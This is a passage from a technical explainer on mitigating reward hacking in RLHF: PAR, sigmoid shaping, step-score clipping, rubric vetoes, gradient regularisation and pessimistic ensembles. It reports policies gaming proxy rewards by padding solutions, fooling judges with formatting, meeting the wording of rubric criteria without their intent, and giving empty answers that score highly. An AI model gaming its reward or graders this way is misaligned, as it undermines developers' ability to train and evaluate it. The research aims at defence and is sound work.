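Reading the sum as "and" assumes that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on the two properties are independent. That assumption would fail if both reward models overrated a confident tone.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with separate 220-million-parameter reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained with PPO at a range of KL penalties. For harmlessness, the reference response was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw reward at every distance from the reference policy,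 as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. They also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small one, so it could reveal errors specific to the small model but probably not a bias in the comparisons.

In the combined test, a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. It already led at small distances from the reference policy, where there was little reward hacking, so the team attributes that part of the gain to the "and" effect. At larger distances, the raw reward's results deteriorated and the gap grew. The reference levels replace the weights as the way to balance the two properties. A lower level for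 one property makes its reward saturate earlier, so more of the optimisation goes to the other. The team says its levels are probably not the best ones.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

r′ = σ( r − r_ref )

averaged over ten reference responses by default, although one worked about as well. The reference responses come from the reference policy. The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the policy's response would beat a reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1.

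The design bounds the reward and makes it rise fast at first, then saturate gradually. Training starts from the reference policy, so early responses score about the same as the reference responses. This puts r − r_ref close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, using PPO with β set to 0.005 and about 33,000 examples from a public preference dataset. The reward model's preferences matched the labels in about 70% of held-out comparisons. Every run, including the one labelled unshaped, also penalised responses over a length limit. After one pass through the data (an epoch), the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates below are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a second benchmark, scored from 0 to 10.

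| Reward in PPO | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipped | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had collapsed. One policy trained on the unshaped reward answered a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a nonsensical string of technical and cosmic phrases. Clipping and standardising the reward did not prevent collapse, which fits the idea that a ceiling tied to running statistics rises as the policy exploits the reward.

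Min–max scaling came close to PAR's results even though it is linear. It increases the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, and does so further whenever a new record score widens the range. Much of the protection in this experiment may therefore come from the balance between reward and penalty. Direct tests were consistent with this: raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate, and a lower fixed ceiling on the raw score had a similar effect.

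Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the KL penalty did not improve true reward, but they compared policies at equal divergence from the starting point. Fu compares policies after equal amounts of training, when one with a larger β has moved less from that point. In a second epoch, the win rate fell under min–max scaling but stayed high under PAR, so the bend does appear to help in longer runs.

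The log-sigmoid's poor result is harder to explain. Above the reference value, its curve is almost the same as PAR's. At 3 points above, for example, the slopes are 0.047 and 0.045. Below the reference value, the log-sigmoid falls without limit, while PAR's sigmoid levels off at 0. Fu's log-sigmoid runs also set the reference value at the 85th percentile, while PAR used ordinary responses. Finally, Wang and colleagues tried many values of β, whereas Fu and colleagues list only one for these runs. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

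### A benefit during training

At β = 0.005, the optimal policy in the three-answer calculation puts 93% of its probability on the exploit, even with the sigmoid. The numbers are invented and can't represent Gemma's real responses, but they make it unlikely that PAR works by ensuring that the optimal policy is safe. Its benefit must come largely from how training proceeds and how far it has got when it stops.

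PPO learns from responses that the policy writes. Under the raw score, the exploit earns 17 points more than a good answer, while a good answer earns only 3 more than a plain one. Under the sigmoid, these gaps are 0.05 and 0.45, so coming across the exploit now and then pushes the policy towards it much less. Because one network answers all the prompts, training on the sigmoid also gains more from repairing a poor answer to one prompt than from raising an already high score on another.

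Fu and colleagues emphasise the effect on PPO's critic, which predicts the expected reward. Large and erratic rewards make those predictions poor, which leads to overly large policy updates. In their runs, the critic's error was lower and steadier with PAR than with the unshaped reward. They also prove that the variance of the total reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)² if every token's reward is between −1 and 1. At their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the theorem explains little by itself. More usefully, PAR's reward lies between 0 and 1 before the KL penalty is added, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25.

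If the critic matters this much, PAR should help less with a method that has none. The team tested this on a second dialogue dataset, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. With PPO, three of the four base models exploited the unshaped reward:

- Gemma2-2B's win rate declined gradually after about 10,000 steps.
- Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero.
- Llama3.1-8B, from Meta, collapsed between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps, while with PAR its win rate stayed above 60%.
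- Qwen3-4B-Base, from Alibaba, showed no collapse with either reward.

The differences between the unshaped reward and PAR were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Both rewards were stable on Gemma2-2B, and both led to mild hacking late in training on Gemma2-9B. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward and ended near 62% with PAR. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81% for PAR. With A2C, which does have a critic, the unshaped reward collapsed on both Gemma models but not on Llama, so an unstable critic is probably only part of the explanation.

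The way GRPO normalises scores is another reason to flatten the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that these two steps cancel only shifts and rescalings of the reward, so a curved transformation still has an effect. In a group of two plain answers, two good ones and one exploit, with the scores from the example, GRPO turns the raw scores into −0.69 for plain, −0.29 for good and 1.97 for the exploit, which makes the good answers less likely. With the sigmoid, the normalised scores are −1.22, 0.75 and 0.95, so the good answers gain almost as much as the exploit.

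This protection disappears once the policy has stopped writing plain answers. A group of four good answers and one exploit has only two distinct scores. Standardising gives each good answer −0.5 and the exploit 2, whether the gap between their original scores was 17 points or 0.05. *Controlling Sharpening* proves a similar cancellation for rewards that take only two values, and notes that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids it.

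The team's own account of PAR's limits also suggests that PAR mainly improves the course of training. It does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through a run). Its main advantage is a longer stretch in which both reward and win rate are high, so the exact stopping point matters less. Training can be stopped when the reward levels off. The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% therefore compares the ends of two runs, one of which had collapsed, and is weak evidence of what PAR would add to a run stopped in time. Direct preference optimisation, which uses no reward model, already did well on this kind of data and beat PAR in several of the later tests.

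Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses from the PAR runs on Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three quarters of the pairs and with the other researcher on 78%. This supports the automated judge, but the sample contained no responses from policies trained on the unshaped reward, so people have not checked the difference between PAR and the unshaped reward.

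### Where to put the bend

Fu and colleagues leave open how quickly the reward should rise and saturate, but their results rule out some choices. With a steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference response, the policy improved slowly, and reward hacking followed once the sigmoid abruptly saturated. Sigmoid-like functions also did worse when applied without subtracting the reference response's reward. Learning slows wherever the function is flat. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that however accurate a reward model is, training is slow if the current policy's responses all receive nearly the same reward. At 5 points below the reference response, the sigmoid's slope is under 0.007, so a policy stuck with very poor answers to a hard prompt gets almost no extra reward for improving them slightly.

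Data can guide the placement and width of the bend in the reward curve. In the PAR experiments, the reward model's probability that a response beat the reference tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8, and less well beyond that. A designer could place the bend near that point, but finding it requires a trusted judge. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026), which trains image generators, uses a smooth ceiling shaped like the log-sigmoid and sets the width of the bend to half the interquartile range of the scores that real images receive.

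Bounding the reward does not help if the reward never saturates. In a preliminary experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had a judge model compare two of the policy's own solutions and gave a reward of 1 to the preferred solution and 0 to the other. The policy exploited this reward faster than the ordinary one, in which the judge assessed solutions one at a time. One solution in each pair wins however good both are, so the policy can always gain by making its solutions more appealing to the judge. PAR instead compares responses with those of a fixed reference policy, so the policy has little left to gain once it reliably beats them.

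Replacing the score with a rank removes the need to choose a curve. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) defines a response's reward as the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than it does, and *InfAlign* (2024) calibrates scores in a similar way. Any strictly increasing transformation of the raw score leaves these ranks unchanged. In the three-answer example, the ranks are 0.9, 0.9999 and 1, so the exploit's reward is only 0.0001 higher than the good answer's. Even at β = 0.005, the best policy produces the good answer with 99.9% probability and the exploit with 0.1%.

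That result depends on how rare the exploit is. If the reference policy wrote the good answer and the exploit 5% of the time each, the ranks would be 0.9, 0.95 and 1, and the exploit would become about 22,000 times as likely as the good answer. Ranking therefore offers little protection against an exploit that is already common in the reference policy's answers, such as padding. It also treats a rare excellent answer the same way as a rare exploit.

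### The order stays the same

Applying a strictly increasing function to the reward never changes the order of the responses to a prompt. If the exploit has the highest raw score, it still has the highest score after a sigmoid, log-sigmoid or rank transform. Subtracting r_ref doesn't change the order either, because it shifts every score by the same amount.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so none of these transformations affects it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) states that this holds for any strictly increasing recalibration of the score. In the example, a developer who samples 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of drawing the exploit at least once. If the exploit is among the samples, best-of-N selects it with or without the sigmoid.

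There are two exceptions. The first is a hard ceiling, which isn't strictly increasing and can create ties, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) assumes don't occur. With a ceiling of 3 and ties broken at random, best-of-N would return the exploit only about 0.1% of the time, but with a ceiling of 5 it would still return the exploit whenever it appeared. The second is a sum of several rewards, where transforming each one before adding them can change which response has the highest total. Wang and colleagues obtained gains with best-of-N this way.

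Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers, but training also depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. In the previous section's example, people prefer a concise answer but the reward model favours a padded one. A sigmoid centred on the concise answer's score cuts the padded answer's advantage at β = 1 from a factor of about 2.7 to about 1.3. No increasing function of the score can rank the concise answer higher, so the designer would need information other than the score, such as the word count.

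## What changes when the reward comes from tests, graders or step scores?

The transformations in the previous section act on a reward model's score, which can take any value. Many current models learn from other kinds of reward. Yang and colleagues list rewards from a language model acting as a judge and rewards from fixed rules, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs code against unit tests. They also describe process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole.

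Reward shaping needs a range of scores to transform, and a pessimistic estimate needs a measure of uncertainty, but a pass/fail test provides neither. Step scores and graded checklists have many parts, so how the designer combines them matters more than how any one score is transformed.

### Tests with two outcomes

Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. For those two values, any function f satisfies

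f(r) = f(0) + ( f(1) − f(0) ) · r

A sigmoid or a cap can therefore only shift and rescale a pass/fail reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. If a share p of the group passes, and f(1) is greater than f(0), the normalised rewards are

- pass: √( (1 − p) / p )
- fail: −√( p / (1 − p) )

The function f cancels out, so capping the reward has no effect. In versions of GRPO that subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, the gap f(1) − f(0) remains, but it only rescales the reward, much like changing β.

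The two formulas also imply that GRPO pushes hardest towards exploiting a gap in a test when the policy can't yet solve the problem honestly. Suppose one response in a group of eight passes by exploiting the gap, while seven honest attempts fail. The exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. If four of the honest attempts had also passed, the exploit would have got only 0.77. Once all eight responses use the exploit, their rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy.

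Pessimism is equally limited, because a test result includes no estimate of uncertainty. Rerunning the test normally gives the same result, so the uncertainty u is zero for both gamed and legitimate passes. A designer can create disagreement only by adding a different check, such as a second set of tests or a grader that reads the code.

An extra check can be exploited too. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) describes a mathematics run that combined an answer checker with step scores. At training step 361, the checker began to pass long, highly repetitive responses, and by step 365 the training had collapsed. The researchers then added a repetition detector and gave flagged responses a reward of 0 instead of 1. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

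### Why a sum of step scores rewards padding

Process reward models learn from solutions in which people or programs have labelled each step right or wrong. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of rewards, so the obvious way to use step scores is to add them up. If most steps score above zero, a longer solution then gets more reward, whether or not the extra steps help.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the damage from step scores in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (This is a different Gao from the one who led the gold-score experiments.) They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 5 and each step earned up to 1, so six high-scoring steps were worth more than a correct answer.

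With the correctness reward alone, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With summed step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data. The model wrote more and more steps, and eventually some were just a single word or an emoji. One such solution earned a total of 146, although its last steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each.

Two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by the solution's length, did not reliably fix this. When the researchers padded correct solutions in several ways, each remedy still gave some of the padded versions higher rewards than the originals. Standardising the step scores only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

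### Clipping, differences and the minimum

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies that put an upper bound on the total reward. The n steps of a solution have scores r₁, … , r_n.

- Clip: r′_k = min( r_k − η, 0 ), where η is a threshold that the designer sets
- Delta: r′_k = r_k − r_{k+1}, except that the second-to-last step keeps its own score and the last step gets 0

Clip caps each step's reward at zero, so adding steps never raises the total. With Delta, the step scores cancel in pairs when summed, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only r₁.

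Cheng and colleagues took a third approach and scored a solution by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one receives that step's score, and later steps receive nothing. They borrowed the idea from best-of-N selection, where developers often rank solutions by their lowest step score.

The table applies these rules to an invented four-step solution with an error in the third step. Each entry is the undiscounted reward from that step onwards, which training uses to judge the step. The last column shows the total for the whole solution if the policy repeats the second step ten more times at the same score.

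| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (error) | Step 4 | Total after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the step itself | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |
| Sum | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

A flawless solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 has a sum of 3.4, a third of the padded wrong solution's sum. The other three rules don't reward the padding, but they treat the error differently. The flawless solution gets 0 under Clip and 0.8 under the minimum, so both rules rank it above the wrong solution.

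Under Delta, both solutions total 0.9, and only the low value for the third step reflects the error. Delta therefore relies on a separate reward for correct answers. It also lacks the full guarantee of potential-based shaping, because the policy generates the first step and can still gain by choosing one that the reward model scores too highly.

Clip's effect depends on η. With η at 0.1, every step in the example gets zero reward, including the incorrect one. Raising η to 0.95 makes every step's reward negative, which favours short solutions regardless of quality.

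Cheng's group approximated the minimum with a weighted average of the scores, giving each score r_k a weight proportional to exp(−r_k / T). They set T, another hand-chosen number, to 0.1. In the example, this gives 0.23 instead of 0.2, and the ten repeats raise it only to 0.24.

### How well the remedies worked

For the small Qwen model, Clip and Delta together turned a harmful reward into a slightly useful one, bringing accuracy on MATH to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the correctness reward alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the correctness reward on every measure but one. Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 83.30% before training to 83.38% after it. All of these runs also had access to the correct answers, so they don't show whether Clip and Delta would be enough without an answer checker.

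*Stop Summation* includes runs in which the reward came only from step scores, with no check against correct answers. The process reward model that gave the scores was trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30, below the 39.5 of the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using the minimum step score instead did about as well as using an answer checker. The individual benchmark results average 48.3 for both, although the paper prints 49.3 for the step scores. Runs with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with the answer checker to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

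Giving the correct answers to a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, the mixed reward averaged 46.0, compared with about 45.3 for either reward alone. The mixed reward also scored highest on both other base models, by 2 to 3 points, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than the overall average suggests.

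All these scores come from the best saved checkpoint. When the reward was the minimum step score, with no check against correct answers, reward hacking returned at about training step 270. It occurred in every run of this kind. The model wrote empty or irrelevant responses, such as a polite phrase with no solution. The process reward model gave these high scores because it scores each step from the text up to that point and can't account for whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum doesn't correct this, because a response with one step has only one score. It may even encourage very short responses, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

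Another failure came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each reward. When the researchers averaged the other responses' rewards per step, responses with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model learned to write its whole response as one very long step. Averaging over tokens avoided this. Other changes to how rewards are combined will likely have similar side effects, because the rest of the training algorithm is designed for summed rewards.

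### Checklists that trade one fault for another

For open-ended tasks such as writing or medical advice, developers often give a language-model grader a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for the particular prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. The grader marks each criterion s_i as 1 (met) or 0 (not met), and the reward is

r(x, y) = ( w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m ) / ( sum of the positive weights ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

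Criteria that describe something to avoid have negative weights. The upper limit never has any effect, because a perfect response scores exactly 1. But once penalties have brought the score down to the lower limit of 0, further violations don't reduce it.

The weakness of this formula is that a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for the right drug dose and 1 point for each of seven easier items. A response with the wrong dose and all seven easy items scores 0.7, while one with the right dose and three easy items scores 0.6. Flattening the score doesn't help. A ceiling of 0.7, for example, would make the response with the wrong dose tie with a perfect one.

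A rubric can also be incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained policy can win under a rubric that a strong grader applies correctly, yet lose when graders of the same class judge overall quality without it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites such a case from Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in which the rubric-based grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while graders without the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4%.

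About 90% of that rubric's weight was on criteria that a response could meet by stating something. The trained model's responses became more complete but also wordier and less accurate. An ensemble of graders using the same rubric would probably have agreed on the high scores.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that rubric rewards follow the same rise and fall as the gold score when researchers test the policy on prompts unlike those in training. Its remedy is to keep the rubric but score a random selection of its criteria each time.

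### Vetoes

A veto prevents easy criteria from making up for a serious failure. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, multiply the rubric score by the verdict on every veto criterion:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) · v₁ · v₂ · …

Each v is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If the right dose is a veto criterion, the response with the wrong dose drops from 0.7 to 0 and the other stays at 0.6. Unlike a sigmoid, a veto can reverse the order of two responses, so it also affects best-of-N.

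*CARE* adds veto criteria during training. At each step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring response to a prompt with a reference response, which GPT-4.1 wrote in advance with access to the rubric. If the policy's response satisfies the wording of a criterion but not its intent, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a veto. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric checked only whether the output was a script, and the model returned computer code. The new veto required a broadcast script. If the judge finds no exploit, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two responses into a stricter criterion.

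The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, trained with GRPO on about 9,000 prompts. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 79.3 on Arena-Hard 2.0 and 87.3 on InfoBench.

| Reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Repairs during training, weighted average | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Repairs during training, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Full method: repairs, veto and stricter criteria | 10.7 | 83.9 |

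Giving new criteria a veto worked better than averaging the same kind of criteria into the score, but repairing the rubric seems to be what kept training stable. Li and colleagues also tracked how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to the reference responses. With the fixed rubric, this win rate peaked at about step 100 of 300 and then declined. With repairs during training, it levelled off without a clear decline, whether or not the new criteria had a veto. Only the full method kept improving to the end.

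A veto also makes a mistaken criterion more harmful, because a good response that breaks it scores 0. *CARE* depends on the reference responses to avoid such mistakes. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions when it had a reference response and with 67.1% when it didn't. Developers without a good reference response would have much less reason to trust an automatic veto. If every response in a GRPO group breaks a veto criterion, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

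Multiplying by zero works because rubric scores can't be negative. If a response's score were −0.5, a veto of this kind would raise it to 0. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided veto:

r′ = r − v · max( r, 0 )

Here v is 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise. When v is 1, a score of 1.5 falls to 0, and a score of −0.5 stays the same. Avoiding the exploit earns no bonus, so the policy has no new reward to optimise.

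*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, uses a veto that cancels credit for both the final answer and the rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles serious violations, such as repetition or switching languages, separately from the other criteria. It also uses programs instead of a language-model grader where possible, to leave less room for exploitation. These designs all require a person or judge model to identify the exploit first.

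### Changing the learning rule instead

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how the policy learns from the reward without changing the reward itself. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks in the reward, where an odd format earns a high score and a small change to the response loses it. True quality rarely differs that much between nearly identical responses.

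Suppose the true rewards of two very similar responses can differ by at most 1, but the proxy separates them by more than 3. The researchers' bound implies that each such pair adds at least 0.1, on average, to the Bradley–Terry loss beyond what a perfect reward model would have. Steering the policy away from narrow peaks should therefore keep it where the proxy is more accurate. Their method maximises

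E[ r(x, y) ] − κ · ‖g‖²

The gradient g describes how the expected reward changes as the policy's weights change, and κ sets the size of the penalty for steepness. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance ε along it, and computes the gradient again with the same responses. It uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the weights in a direction that reduces the steepness. In one set of runs, the extra computation lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

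The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. The first three rows show win rates against reference responses, and the others show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
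| Reward model, 3 | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Answer checker, 0.5 | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Answer checker, 1.5 | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge model, 0.5 | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge model, 1.5 | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The largest differences are in the last two rows, where the judge was a small language model that was given the correct solution. Without regularisation, the policy learned to fool the judge with unusual formatting, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse, but rewards from the judge still gave worse results than rewards from the answer checker, by 15 points for the smallest model.

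The runs with an answer checker also rewarded formatting, which could earn up to 3 points in total, compared with 2 for correctness. Without regularisation, the smaller policy perfected the format at the expense of accuracy.

For the reward-model rows, GPT-4.1-nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results, so any bias it has can't be detected from the win rates. For the mathematics rows, the researchers did not tune the KL coefficient β, so a better value might narrow the gap.

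The method needs both κ and ε. The researchers kept ε at 0.001 throughout and used the same value for κ in the mathematics runs. For the reward-model runs, they had to tune κ, as they did β. In a summarisation test with one run per setting, the win rate was 58.4% at κ = 0.001, 48.7% at 0.0003 and 47.6% at 0.01.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested a related method that keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference policy with the current policy every few hundred steps. If each round is solved exactly, k rounds of training with penalty β have the same optimum as one round with β/k. But on the summarisation task, the resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by a gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β that they tried did as well. As with PAR, the benefit seems to come from the path training takes, which the researchers say passes through flatter regions.

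The researchers acknowledge that gradient regularisation could favour a broad exploit over a narrow one, although they did not see this happen. A flawed pass/fail test could create a broad exploit. If every response the policy writes passes the test, honestly or not, all the rewards are equal, so the gradient of the expected reward is zero and the method applies no penalty.

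## How can a reward be lowered where the evidence is thin?

The defences described so far treat a score of 3 the same way whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar responses or from none. Pessimistic methods lower the score when the training data had no similar responses and leave it almost unchanged when there were thousands. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to learn from a fixed dataset without trying out its choices. RLHF has a similar difficulty because the policy can generate any number of new responses, but people have judged only the old ones.

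### Choosing by a lower bound

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate responses to a prompt, all with a true value of 0. Ninety of them resemble responses that people have often compared, so the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other ten are unusual, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best of the 90 scores about 0.5 on average, and the best of the ten scores about 1.5. One of the ten unusual candidates gets the top score about 97% of the time.

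A pessimistic developer instead ranks the candidates by a lower confidence bound, r − λ · u, where u is the standard deviation of the error. With λ = 1.5, the best unusual candidate scores about 0.04 on average and the best common one about 0.19. Unusual candidates still win about 37% of the time, but the average winning score falls from about 1.5 to about 0.4, much closer to the true value of 0. Every candidate has that same true value, so the choice makes no difference here. If the unusual ones were worth −0.5, the developer would pick one about 82% of the time using the raw score and about 13% of the time using the lower bound.

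Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) illustrate the same problem in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* with a set of actions that are all worth 0, one of which appears only once in the data. They call this problem spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the error in its estimated value come from the same dataset. A learner that can test its choices is usually given a bonus for uncertainty, since trying an overrated action soon corrects its estimate. An offline learner can't make that correction, so Jin and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty.

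The penalty comes with a guarantee, which takes three steps to prove for a single choice. Let r\* be the true reward, y\* the best response and ŷ the one with the highest lower bound. Assume that no score is wrong by more than λ · u. Then

r\*(ŷ) ≥ r(ŷ) − λ · u(ŷ) ≥ r(y\*) − λ · u(y\*) ≥ r\*(y\*) − 2λ · u(y\*)

The first and last steps use the assumption about the errors, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest lower bound. The chosen response is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2λ · u(y\*). Other poorly covered responses do not affect this limit, however many there are. Choosing by the raw score gives a limit of λ · u(y\*) + λ · u(ŷ), which also depends on the uncertainty about the chosen response. That uncertainty tends to be large when responses are chosen by raw score.

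Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions with many steps, where the uncertainties along the best policy's path add up. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The guarantee doesn't require the data to cover every action, but it requires a penalty large enough to bound the error everywhere. It is also weak when the best response is itself unusual, because u(y\*) is then large.

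For a linear reward, the data determine u up to a constant factor. Let e be the list of features of a response, and let M be the identity matrix plus the sum of e eᵀ over the dataset. The uncertainty is then

u = √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

In the simplest case, each response has its own feature and n observations in the dataset. The formula then gives u = 1/√(n + 1), which is 1 for a response with no observations, 0.5 after 3 observations and 0.1 after 99.

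### Comparisons reveal only differences

Jin's analysis assumes that the dataset contains rewards, whereas RLHF has only people's choices between responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) adapts the lower bound to this case. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the last layer of a pretrained language model, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The data define a set of plausible weights around the best-fitting ones. The pessimistic policy is the one with the highest worst-case average reward over that set.

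The paper gives an example with four possible responses. The usual method, picking the response with the highest fitted reward, loses at least 0.1 on average compared with the best response, regardless of the number of comparisons n. With the pessimistic choice, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The reward model in this example has the right form and its labels are unbiased, so the failure comes entirely from uneven coverage.

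Comparisons can leave the absolute scores of responses uncertain in a way that reward data don't. Suppose one response has the features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the weight of the second feature but not the first, which both share. The absolute score of either response is therefore almost completely uncertain, and a penalty based on that uncertainty could be enormous. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference vector from all the features, which doesn't change the estimated ranking. If they subtract (1, 0), the two responses become (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the remaining uncertainty is modest. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

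The exact method doesn't carry over to a neural network whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest several approximations, including the KL penalty, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The penalty is a crude substitute, since it measures how far the policy has drifted rather than how much evidence is missing.

### Three rules for an ensemble

The usual way to get error bars from a neural reward model is to train an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for turning the members' scores r₁, … , r_K into one reward:

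- mean: the average of the scores
- minimum: the lowest score
- variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores

The mean isn't pessimistic, because one member that greatly overrates a response still raises the average. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no λ to set. The variance penalty resembles the lower confidence bound but uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the penalty, and the right λ depends on the scale of the scores.

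*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the June 2026 paper by Hahami and colleagues, derives all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who may replace the distribution of scores p with a less favourable one, Q, but pays for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

r′ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β · log E_p[ exp( −r / β ) ]

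For an ensemble, p gives each member equal weight. Suppose five reward models score a response 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and β is 1. The adversary shifts about 97% of the weight to the model that scored it −2, which lowers the average score to −1.87. The penalty for moving the weights away from p adds 1.45, so the pessimistic reward is −1.87 + 1.45 = −0.42.

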